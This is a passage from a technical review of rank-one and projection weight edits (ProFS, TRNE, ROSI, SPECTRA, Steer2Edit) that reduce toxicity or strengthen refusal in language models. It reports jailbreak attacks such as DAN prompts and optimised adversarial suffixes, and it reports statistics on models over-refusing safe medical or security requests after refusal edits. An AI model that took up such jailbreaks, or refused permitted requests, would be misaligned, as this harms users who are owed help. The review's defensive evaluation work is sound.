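The evidence that all layers share one toxic subspace is weaker than the evidence that the edit works. Duan and colleagues multiplied a middle layer's toxic direction by 100, added it to the average activation of the first and last layers, and found that the nearest tokens became swear words. This doesn't show that those layers use the direction, because the vocabulary readout is linear, so a large enough multiple of a swear-word direction will produce swear words whatever activation it is added to.

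They also ran DPO and ProFS on newer models, again with 2,000 and 500 pairs. Each cell gives the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity, then a fluency score that falls when a model repeats itself.

| Model | Unchanged | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452, 10.6, 5.41 | 0.392, 11.3, 5.41 | 0.317, 12.5, 5.25 | 0.253, 11.4, 5.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469, 9.7, 5.59 | 0.292, 9.9, 5.35 | 0.227, 10.8, 4.72 | 0.214, 10.1, 5.42 |
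| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427, 9.7, 5.44 | 0.275, 10.7, 5.28 | 0.296, 11.6, 4.24 | 0.245, 11.2, 5.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424, 15.8, 5.40 | 0.291, 15.2, 5.21 | 0.231, 18.8, 4.22 | 0.228, 17.4, 4.94 |

ProFS still lowers toxicity in all four models, but it makes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 much more repetitive, a problem the earlier tests of ability didn't detect. This may be because ProFS uses ten directions per layer, since in GPT-2 the third and fourth directions were already about topics. GLOSS does better on both toxicity and fluency, though its toxicity score on Gemma 2 is nearly the same as that of ProFS.

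As a control, Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one. Toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of directions matters. Perplexity still rose, and in Qwen3 8B it reached 13.8, higher than with GLOSS. Projecting out even a handful of 4,096 directions can evidently harm the model.

The bad-word list steers GLOSS towards explicit language, and Duan and colleagues don't test hostility without swearing. GLOSS also removes some content that isn't abusive. In Llama 3.1, the second direction promotes "male", "female" and words about sexual violence. When a prompt begins a news report of a woman accusing a man of putting his hand somewhere, the unedited model describes a sexual assault, while the edited model describes him going through the wallet in her bag. The toxicity score falls from 0.879 to 0.121, but anyone who wanted the model to summarise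 court cases would count the change from assault to theft as damage.

### How close projection comes to a step of DPO

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. The argument uses a much simpler model, in which one matrix $W$ connects the text's vector $x$ to the next token $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto e^{\,w_y\cdot Wx},$$

where $w_y$ is the token's output embedding. At the start of training, DPO's first step changes $W$ in proportion to

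$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i\Big(w^{\text{non}}_i\,(x^{\text{non}}_i)^{\top}-w^{\text{tox}}_i\,(x^{\text{tox}}_i)^{\top}\Big).$$

Substituting the factor model for each $x$ splits this sum into a part that contains the toxic directions $B$ and others that contain $\mu$, the context and the noise. DPO averages over many pairs to bring out the toxic part. Singular value decomposition extracts it directly, which explains the word "denoised" and why fewer pairs should be enough.

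Uppaal and colleagues calculated the actual gradient of DPO's first step for GPT-2's MLP output matrices and measured what share of its length lies in the toxic subspace. The share was far above the $\sqrt{2/1024}$, or about 4%, expected for a random matrix and a two-direction subspace. It was larger in later layers and grew with the number of preference pairs. But it stayed below one half in every layer, so more than three quarters of the gradient's squared length lay outside the subspace that ProFS removes.

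The derivation also doesn't fully match the edit ProFS makes. In the formula, the toxic directions are on the right of each product, where they affect how $W$ reads its input, but ProFS multiplies $W$ on the left, which changes what it writes. The match is closer if the embeddings of toxic words lie in the toxic subspace, which is plausible for swear words but isn't part of the proof.

A bigger difference between the two methods is that only DPO depends on the sign of the preference. Flipping every label would reverse DPO's first step and teach the model to be toxic, but it would leave ProFS's edit almost unchanged. DPO also makes the preferred text more likely, and a projection has no equivalent.

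The argument covers only one training step, while real training takes many. In later steps, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that the full run shifts activations across all MLP neurons. The theory reasonably explains why the differences between paired texts are a good place to look for an edit, but it doesn't make ProFS a substitute for everything that DPO learns.

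### Locating layers and subtracting one direction

ProFS edits every layer from a chosen point upwards. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, try to find the few layers that matter and make a rank-one change there. They call the edit TRNE, for toxicity reduction via neuron editing.

The method chooses which layers to edit using toxic sentences and neutral paraphrases from the ParaDetox dataset. For each text, it calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It then uses backpropagation to measure how sensitive this entropy is to each attention and MLP block. A block's score is its average gradient size on toxic texts minus its average on neutral ones. By default, the method edits the five highest-scoring layers, and it requires no training.

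This score measures how much a block affects the model's confidence on toxic text, not how much toxicity the block writes, so slang or unusual spelling could also raise it. The highest-scoring MLP layers are among the first six in TinyLlama but are layers 19 to 23 in Llama 3.2 3B, so Beniwal and Singh's general conclusion that toxicity sits mostly in early MLP layers doesn't fit the second model.

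For each chosen layer, they record the input to the output matrix at the last token, which in an MLP is the list of neuron activations. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ be its averages over toxic and neutral texts. The MLP edit is

$$W'=W-\alpha\,\frac{W(\mu_T-\mu_N)\,\mu_T^{\top}}{\|\mu_T\|^2}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the average toxic input now gives $W\mu_N$, the output that the average neutral input gave before the edit. With $\alpha=2$, the output moves past the neutral average and ends as far beyond it as it was on the toxic side before the edit. The published results use strengths of 2, 5 and 20.

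Beniwal and Singh argue that neutral text passes through unchanged because it is perpendicular to $\mu_T$, but neutral texts that paraphrase the toxic ones are unlikely to be. Suppose the toxic average is $\mu_T=(10,1)$ and the neutral average is $\mu_N=(10,0)$, where the first entry represents what all text has in common. The neutral average then receives 100/101, or about 99%, of the correction applied to the toxic average. ProFS centres its differences to protect this common part, but TRNE leaves it in the vector meant to detect toxicity.

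To prevent damage, the method is meant to limit the size of the edit by scaling down any change that exceeds 10% of the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). But a rank-one change concentrates its whole norm in one direction, so it can be large in that direction and still be within the limit. If a matrix stretches 2,048 directions equally, a rank-one change at the limit is $0.1\sqrt{2048}$, or about 4.5, times as large as the matrix's stretch in any direction.

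The paper reports tests on five models of 1 to 3 billion weights, using two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard. It highlights these cases, all edits to MLP layers.

| Model | Layers, strength | Unsafe by LlamaGuard | Unsafe by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5, 2 | 0.4% → 0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5, 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
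| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10, 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10, 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10, 20 | 2.2% → 0% | 39.8% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

TinyLlama's result is the only large improvement that keeps the model usable. The unedited Llama 3.2 scores 37.8% in one row and 39.8% in another, so differences of two points can arise by chance, and Gemma's gain of 3.4 points is weak evidence. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 outputs per test. If so, unsafe outputs on LlamaGuard fell from two to none, which Beniwal and Singh call complete elimination.

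At a strength of 20, the models collapse despite the norm limit. Llama 3.2 gets a perfect safety score for incoherent text, while Gemma's PolyGuard score worsens by 21 points as its perplexity passes 1,700. Beniwal and Singh recommend editing three to five layers at strengths of 1 to 5. They don't compare the chosen layers with random ones, or the toxic direction with a random direction, so the experiments can't show that locating the layers helped.

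Editing attention layers sometimes backfired, raising PolyGuard's rate by 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama 3.2. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edit makes models refuse more and that PolyGuard penalises refusals. The formula could also explain the increase. In the MLP, they multiply $\mu_T-\mu_N$ by $W$ to turn it into a direction in the residual stream. For attention, they skip this step when the matrix is square, so the vector they subtract from the matrix's output belongs to its input space and has an arbitrary meaning in the output space.

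Their second method, Meow2X, scales down the output of selected layers during generation instead of editing the weights. It can be just as disruptive. In one test on Llama 3.2, suppressing the selected MLP layers at full strength raised perplexity from 13 to 135, while a milder setting raised it to 22.

### Subtracting compared with projecting

A projection is also a subtraction, but the matrix itself determines the amount. Removing one direction $v$ gives

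$$W'=W-v\,(W^{\top}v)^{\top},$$

a rank-one update whose input direction, $W^{\top}v$, picks up exactly what $W$ would have written along $v$. The two cancel for every input. TRNE takes its input direction from the average toxic text and its strength from the editor, so it removes too little on some inputs and too much on others.

This makes projection safer in one respect, because it can shorten a block's output but never lengthen it, and applying it a second time changes nothing. Subtraction has no such limit, which helps explain why TRNE can raise perplexity into the thousands. Projection can still ruin a model if it removes a direction the model depends on, as the uncentred version of ProFS shows. With projection, the number of directions and layers plays the role of edit strength.

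Removing several directions is useful when a behaviour takes several forms, such as swearing and sexual language, but each extra direction increases the risk of removing something harmless. A single direction is easier to inspect. In principle, subtraction could depend on the input, as model surgery's gate edit does, whereas projection applies equally to a toxic sentence and a medical report.

Subtraction also depends on the direction's sign, so mislabelled data can make it fail, but it can move a model towards a chosen end of the axis. Increasing refusals requires adding a shift towards the refusing end, because projecting out the axis between refusing and complying would weaken the model's ability to refuse.

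## Strengthening refusal with a rank-one change to every output matrix

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) shifts a model towards refusal by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on an earlier finding that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the hidden states. The edit needs no training, and it raised refusals of harmful requests in all nine ordinary chat models tested and in four models whose developers had tuned them to ignore safety. Why it works is less clear, because the formula doesn't quite do what its description suggests.

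### From fifty pairs to an update

The safety direction $\hat s$ is a difference of means, scaled to length one, that points from harmless instructions towards harmful ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed it from 50 pairs of instructions, using the hidden state at one layer, typically at the prompt's last token, just before the model generates its answer. Each layer gives a different candidate, and they kept the one that worked best on a validation set.

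For every output matrix $W$, the edit is

$$W' = W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$ and $\alpha$ is the edit strength.

The update to each matrix has rank one, but the edit changes a large part of the model. In Llama 2 7B, the attention and MLP output matrices hold about two billion weights, nearly 30% of the total, whereas model surgery changes 1%. Anyone with the original model can still reproduce the edit from only the 4,096 entries of $\hat s$ and the value of $\alpha$, because $\bar w$ comes from the original weights.

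### The push depends on an average coordinate

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the update as a small, consistent push towards refusal. To see what it does, let $h$ be the input to a matrix with $d$ rows $w_1,\dots,w_d$. The dot product of $\bar w$ with $h$ is

$$\bar w\cdot h=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\cdot h=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(Wh)_i ,$$

which is the average coordinate of the block's original output. Writing $m(Wh)$ for that average, the edited output is

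$$W'h = Wh+\alpha\,m(Wh)\,\hat s .$$

The edit pushes the hidden state in proportion to the average coordinate, so when the average is negative, the edit pushes the state away from refusal. Adding a constant vector would instead push every input equally far in the same direction.

A related edit, SPECTRA, makes the push grow with the refusal signal already in the output. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for models that have lost some of their refusals through fine-tuning on medical, legal or financial text. The edit adds $\alpha\,r r^{\top}\Pi W$ to the matrix $W$, where $r$ is a refusal direction and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the matrix writes most on harmful prompts. The push is then $\alpha\,(r\cdot\Pi Wh)$.

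The table compares the three kinds of push for an output with two coordinates, the first of which measures refusal. The edit strength and the constant are both 0.5, and the last column omits $\Pi$ for simplicity.

| Block's output | Average coordinate | ROSI's push | Constant push | Push scaled by the refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| (2, −4) | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
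| (0, 4) | 2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The first two outputs contain the same amount of refusal, but ROSI strengthens it in one and weakens it in the other. The third contains none, and ROSI changes it the most.

Pushes of opposite sign could cancel over the whole network. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, the pushes up to a given layer add up to roughly $\alpha$ times the average coordinate of the stream at that layer (ignoring how later blocks react to the earlier changes). In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that hidden states have on average no component along the vector whose entries are all 1, which amounts to an average coordinate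 near zero.

The push must therefore be small unless $\alpha$ is large. A vector of 4,096 entries pointing in a random direction typically has an average coordinate of about 1/4,096 of its length. For the push to reach 1% of the output's length, $\alpha$ would then have to be around 40. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't give the values they used.

The edit clearly has an effect, so the average coordinate presumably isn't near zero where it matters. Gupta and colleagues averaged over encyclopedia text, and the few tokens that a chat model sees just before it answers may be unusual. If their average coordinates are reliably positive, ROSI acts on them much like a constant push. Harmful prompts may also happen to have higher averages than harmless ones, which would make the edit selective. That would be somewhat coincidental, since the average coordinate depends on the axes in which the model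 stores its hidden states, and one could rotate those axes and adjust the weights to match without changing anything the model computes. Measuring $m(Wh)$ on both kinds of prompt would show whether the edit is selective. Chhabra and colleagues made the corresponding measurement for SPECTRA on one version of Llama 2, and found that SPECTRA's push was much stronger on harmful prompts at the last prompt token.

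### Harmful and harmless requests

To measure refusal, Abu Shairah and colleagues gave each model 550 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the answers. They measured compliance on 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. The last column gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that succeeded.

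| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | WildJailbreak success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
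| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100 | 100 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100 | 100 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

Six of the nine models already refused over 95% of the direct requests, so the jailbreak results are more informative. The edit reduced jailbreak success on nearly every test where there was room to improve. On DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to act as if it had no rules, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 6.7% in Qwen2.5 3B and from 40.3% to 11.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it fell from 22.5% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5 7B but only from 5.9% to 5.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The edited models remain vulnerable, as more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still work on each Qwen model and on Yi.

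Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest models lose the most compliance, but point out that these models' refusal rate on harmful requests rises by more than their compliance rate falls. Comparing the two percentages directly is misleading because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the edited Qwen2.5 0.5B would refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 710 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. Yi, which has the best ratio of the three models with large gains, would refuse about 18 more harmful requests and 190 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

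### Harder tests of over-refusal

The Alpaca instructions are also an easy test, since few of them touch on a sensitive subject. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 98.8% of them before the edit. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that the same model refused 60.1% of the prompts in a hard subset of OR-Bench, a set of safe requests that look suspicious. Activation steering towards refusal raised that rate to 63.1% at a strength of 0.3 and 76.0% at 1.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their compliance scores could miss a large rise in refusals of requests such as medical or security questions.

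In other work, adding a constant direction at run time has caused substantial over-refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same style. With activation steering, six models refused 22% to 68% of the harmless prompts, up from at most 1.4% without it.

Chhabra and colleagues applied several methods to five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B and counted how many of 1,000 Alpaca instructions the models refused. ROSI raised the refusal rate by 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points, with an average of 7.5. This was much better than adding a constant, which raised it by 94.0 points, but worse than SPECTRA, which raised it by 0.2. ROSI did better in its own paper, where Abu Shairah and colleagues found that it made Llama 2 7B one point more compliant.

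Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning on specialist text, or from a different edit strength. Chhabra and colleagues also report only false refusals for the competing methods, not how often each refused harmful requests. A method looks bad in such a comparison if its strength is set too high, and if a model refuses nearly everything, the intervention was almost certainly too strong. Kasliwal and colleagues avoided this problem by first tuning every method to refuse harmful requests at a comparable rate. The result for ROSI is still a warning that it can reduce compliance several times more on a model its developers didn't test.

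### General ability

Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points in any model. The largest losses were on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Four models lost more than two points on it, including Qwen2.5 0.5B, which lost 4.4. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models. A slight bias towards answering "no" might explain both the BoolQ losses and the TruthfulQA gains.

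Gains on TruthfulQA partly offset the losses in the average score. Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 0.8 points on average over the six tests, but 1.3 without TruthfulQA. None of the six tests requires a long answer, so they don't show whether an edited model has become more evasive when it writes an essay or helps with code.

### Models tuned to ignore safety

Dolphin is a series of models fine-tuned to answer everything. These models respond to harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, so the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of request may have little to do with refusing.

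Abu Shairah and colleagues solved this with a system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation. It told the model to refuse unsafe requests and to begin each refusal with "I am sorry" or "I can't". They put the prompt before both the harmful and the harmless instructions while recording hidden states, then edited the weights and tested the model without the prompt. Because both groups had the same prompt, its direct contribution largely cancels in the subtraction, leaving the difference between requests the model was told to refuse and requests it wasn't.

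The table gives results for the original model and for two edited models, one using the direction found with the system prompt and the other using the direction found without it.

| Dolphin 3.0 model | Harmful requests refused (%): original / with / without | DAN success (%): original / with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 / 46.0 / 18.4 | 90.3 / 65.7 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 / 86.0 / 33.6 | 90.3 / 44.0 / 52.7 |
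| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 / 100 / 88.9 | 90.3 / 82.3 / 81.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 / 92.0 / 47.8 | 80.7 / 64.3 / 84.0 |

With the system prompt, refusals rose by 22 to 36 points, and the models still answered at least 99.4% of the harmless requests. MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points. This trade-off is better than in the small chat models, and the edit required no retraining.

Without the system prompt, three of the four models refused less than before the edit. The smallest also lost 5.2 points on MMLU and 7.4 on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning hadn't completely erased the original safety signal.

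They conclude more generally that these models keep a latent safety direction. At least part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The developers of *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* tell operators to set the system prompt and decide on the model's alignment, so the model is supposed to follow an instruction to refuse. The edit may be making that instructed behaviour permanent rather than reviving an older one. The distinction matters little to someone who wants a safer model, as long as the direction still works once the prompt is removed.

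The results were weaker for jailbreaks than for direct requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues call Dolphin Llama 3.1 8B fully re-aligned because it refused all 550 harmful instructions, but DAN prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time. For Qwen2.5 3B, the direction found without a system prompt made the model refuse fewer direct requests but cut DAN's success rate from 90.3% to 52.7%. The tests used different classifiers, which could explain some of this mismatch. A push whose sign depends on the input could also strengthen refusal on long jailbreak prompts and weaken it on short, plain ones.

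For an ordinary chat model, the system prompt seemed to weaken the edit. With the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B refused 86.0% of harmful requests instead of 92.7%, but answered 98.6% of harmless ones instead of 95.9%. Abu Shairah and colleagues consider this slightly worse. It could equally be a better trade-off, since it keeps half the gain in refusals with under a fifth of the loss in compliance. Testing each direction at several edit strengths would show which one gives more refusals at the same compliance.

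### Missing comparisons

All the jailbreak tests use fixed collections of prompts. A determined attacker would study the edited model and adapt, so the published success rates are best read as a lower limit on what that attacker could achieve. Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA against adaptive attacks. The edit made these attacks much less effective in some models, but one type still succeeded more than 40% of the time in two of the five models.

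Abu Shairah and colleagues write that ROSI is about as robust as methods based on fine-tuning and needs much less computation. But their experiments don't compare the edit with further fine-tuning for safety, whereas Kasliwal and colleagues included a LoRA model trained on refusals among their baselines. Such a baseline may need little training. *Safety at One Shot*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example for a few passes can restore a model's safety after earlier fine-tuning has damaged it. Without such a comparison, ROSI's gains show that the edit works, but not that it is a better choice than a short training run.

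Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a control with a random direction. The Dolphin edits without a system prompt partly make up for this. A poorly chosen direction usually lowered refusals in those edits, so an arbitrary change of this form is unlikely to produce the gains. A proper control would add a random $\hat s$ at the same strength and measure refusals, compliance and jailbreaks together, because Llama Guard can also rate an incoherent answer as safe.

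A separate control should replace $\bar w$ with a random vector of the same length. The edit would still push along the safety direction, but the size of the push would no longer depend on the average coordinate. If refusals rose just as much, the mean row would be an arbitrary choice, and an input vector that responds to harmful requests would probably work better.

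## Choosing attention heads and neurons with a steering direction

ROSI edits every output matrix, adding a rank-one change that depends on the average of the matrix's rows. *Steer2Edit*, published by Sun, Yan and colleagues in 2026, also uses rank-one changes, but it takes the input direction from what each attention head or neuron already writes along the behaviour direction, and it leaves most heads and neurons unchanged. In jailbreak tests, the edited models refused far more often than activation-steered models with similar general ability, although the edit often reduced general ability considerably.

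The method edits individual attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention block contains several heads, which draw on earlier tokens in parallel, and each head has its own editable slice of the block's output matrix. In Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, each slice has 4,096 rows and 128 columns. For a neuron, the method edits the single column that the neuron writes to the residual stream.

Each block also needs a direction $v$. Sun and colleagues collect responses that show the target behaviour and responses that don't, and average the block's output over the tokens of each response. They take $v$ to be the difference between the two groups' means. For safety, they compare refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones, so the direction reflects the topic of the conversation as well as refusal.

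### Deriving the edit

Let $W$ be the weights of one head or neuron and $h$ its input. The edit is

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,u\,k^{\top},$$

which adds $\lambda\,(k\cdot h)\,u$ to the output. Three theorems determine $u$, $k$ and $\lambda$ in turn.

The output direction $u$ follows from a requirement that the edit change the output only along $v$. For every input $h$ and every $z$ perpendicular to $v$, this means

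$$z\cdot\Delta W h=\lambda\,(z\cdot u)(k\cdot h)=0 .$$

If neither $v$ nor the edit is zero, some input has $k\cdot h\neq 0$, so $u$ must be perpendicular to every such $z$ and therefore lie along $v$. This conclusion follows almost directly from the requirement. The requirement assumes that $v$ contains the behaviour and little else, and it applies only to the output of that one head or neuron. Later layers can turn a change along $v$ into other changes.

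For the input direction, Sun and colleagues define a score, $s(h)=v\cdot Wh$, which measures how much the head or neuron writes along $v$ for a given input. They want the edit to be strongest where this score is already large in size, so they choose the $k$ that maximises the absolute correlation between the score and the change the edit makes to it. Since

$$s(h)=(W^{\top}v)\cdot h\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta s(h)=\lambda\,\|v\|\,(k\cdot h),$$

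setting $k$ along $W^{\top}v$ makes one an exact multiple of the other, and the correlation is perfect. The theorem requires $W^{\top}v$ to be non-zero and the score to vary between inputs. It also takes for granted that the model already writes along $v$ on the right inputs. If a head writes towards refusal on medical questions as well as on dangerous ones, strengthening it will increase refusals of both.

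Projection uses the same input direction but always cancels a matrix's output along $v$, whereas this edit can amplify, reduce or reverse that output.

The last step sets the size of each edit. With $\mu$ for the average input, the importance score is

$$g=\cos(v,\,W\mu),$$

which is positive when the average output points along $v$ and negative when it points the other way. The sizes $\lambda_i$ for all heads and neurons together maximise

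$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i-\rho\left(a\sum_i|\lambda_i|+\frac{1-a}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is positive and $a$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The first penalty keeps most edits at exactly zero, and the second restrains the large ones. For a positive $\lambda_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $g_i-\rho a-\rho(1-a)\lambda_i=0$. Negative values work the same way, so the solution is

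$$\lambda_i=\text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho a,\,0)}{\rho(1-a)} .$$

This rule, called soft thresholding, leaves unchanged any head or neuron whose cosine is below $\rho a$ and moves the others in proportion to how far their cosines exceed it. The solution exactly maximises a sum of cosines. The theorem assumes that each head or neuron contributes independently, and it doesn't predict how often the model will refuse.

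Take $v=(1,0)$, a mean activation of 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 and a denominator of 1.

| Neuron's column | Score g | λ | Column after the edit | Average output along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.2 | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.3 → −0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.95) | 0.3 | 0 | unchanged | 0.15 |

The second neuron has a negative $\lambda$, but its first entry still rises because $k$ is also negative and the two minus signs cancel. A neuron has only one input, its activation, so $k$ is either +1 or −1, and here it is −1 because the column points against $v$. On average, the edit always moves the output towards $v$.

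The edit may have the opposite effect on a particular token. If the first neuron's activation is −0.5 instead of 0.5, it writes −0.3 along $v$ before the edit and −0.4 after. Negative activations are common in gated MLPs because the up factor can have either sign.

With settings used in practice, $\lambda$ rises quite steeply with the cosine. Sun and colleagues searched a range of settings for the heads in Llama 2 7B Chat. In the middle of that range, $\rho$ is 0.20 and $a$ is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.16 and the denominator is 0.04. A head with a cosine of 0.20 then gets a $\lambda$ of 1, and one with a cosine of 0.30 gets 3.5.

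### Refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested two models for each of three behaviours. They compared the edit with three kinds of activation steering: adding a direction to every block's output, adding one at a single layer, and adapting the steering to the hidden state. At matched ability, the edit outperformed the strongest of these on average by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning.

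The safety test used harmful requests with suffixes optimised to get past a model's refusals. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a suffix, and the other, ADV-LLM, trains a language model to write suffixes. Ability is the average score on GSM8K, CodeMMLU (programming questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives four models' scores before and after the edit.

| Model | Target | Target score (%) | Ability (%) |
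|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Jailbreaks refused | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Jailbreaks refused | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Jailbreaks refused | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | True answer preferred | 40.3 → 53.1 | 65.8 → 62.7 |

These are large gains against strong attacks. Llama 2 7B refused 29.8% of the ADV-LLM prompts before the edit and 81.2% after it. The refusal rate is also harder to inflate than a safety classifier's score, because incoherent text doesn't count as a refusal.

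But the two Llama 2 models lost much of their ability in exchange for the improvement. The 70B model's GSM8K score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Activation steering at a moderate strength left it with an average ability score of 48.1% and a refusal rate of 78.9%, which many users would prefer. The loss isn't inevitable, since Qwen2.5-VL, which also accepts images, lost almost no ability. In Mistral 7B, the safety test's other main model, single-layer steering reached a trade-off similar to the edit's.

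The losses are partly due to how Sun and colleagues chose their settings. They ran a grid search over $a$ and separate values of $\rho$ for heads and neurons, then ranked the results on held-out data by the target behaviour alone. They used 20 simple prompts to exclude settings that broke the model outright. The coarse and fine grids for Llama 2 7B contain 250 combinations in total. This search takes much less compute than training, but the formula doesn't determine the strength of the edit, and ranking settings by both refusals and ability might favour a milder one.

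The over-refusal test shows the trade-off more fairly. On OR-Bench's hard subset of safe prompts, the edit raised Llama 2 7B's refusal rate from 60.1% to 66.4%. Steering at a strength of 0.5 gave nearly the same rate, 65.8%, but stopped only 60.5% of jailbreaks, while the edit stopped 88.1%. The edit evidently does more than make the model refuse everything more often, though the unedited model already had a very high rate of false refusals.

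Most of the steering baselines can't target individual heads or neurons, and this accounts for some of the edit's lead. Sun and colleagues also tried AUSteer, which scales selected activations while the model runs. One setting stopped 77.2% of jailbreaks with an ability score of 30.2%. The edit stopped 88.2% with a score of 28.0%, which still looks better if safety is the main concern, but the gap is narrower than with the other steering baselines. The search for AUSteer was also smaller, covering 32 combinations.

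The truthfulness result is less convincing. The test checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 3 starts below that, presumably because the false answers are popular misconceptions, so an edit that only made its choices more random would raise the score. With one variant of the edit, Llama 3 scored 0% on all three ability tests but 58.0% on truthfulness, higher than with the version that works. The working version preserves most of the model's ability and also raises its score on a second test of factual accuracy from 41.5% to 54.2%, so randomness is a less likely explanation for its truthfulness gain, but still a possible one.

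The results also depend on which model labels the training responses. The original labels came from QwQ-32B. When Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label the same 408 responses, the two models agreed on 83.8% of them. The new direction raised truthfulness a little less than the original did, to 50.6%, but average ability was 66.3%, slightly above the unedited model's. They didn't search for new settings, so the difference came from the labels.

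For reasoning length, the direction came from the shortest and longest 5% of a model's solutions to GSM8K problems. The short solutions were probably also for easier problems. In Qwen3 4B Thinking, the edit cut average reasoning length on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 6,675 tokens to 4,045, and on CodeMMLU from 4,324 to 3,322.

Ablations by Sun and colleagues suggest that the edit lowers accuracy on hard questions, although they describe accuracy as preserved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a variant that hardly shortened the reasoning scored 67.5%, while the standard edit scored 44.4%. On MATH-500 the scores were much closer, at 96.9% and 92.2%. The edited model seems to stop too early on the problems that most need long reasoning. Steering has the same weakness, so the edit can still offer a better trade-off between accuracy and reasoning length.

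### A few heads or many neurons

The best safety and truthfulness edits changed a few attention heads. For safety, these were mostly in later layers. The best edits for reasoning length slightly changed many MLP neurons across much of the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model implements these behaviours in different kinds of components.

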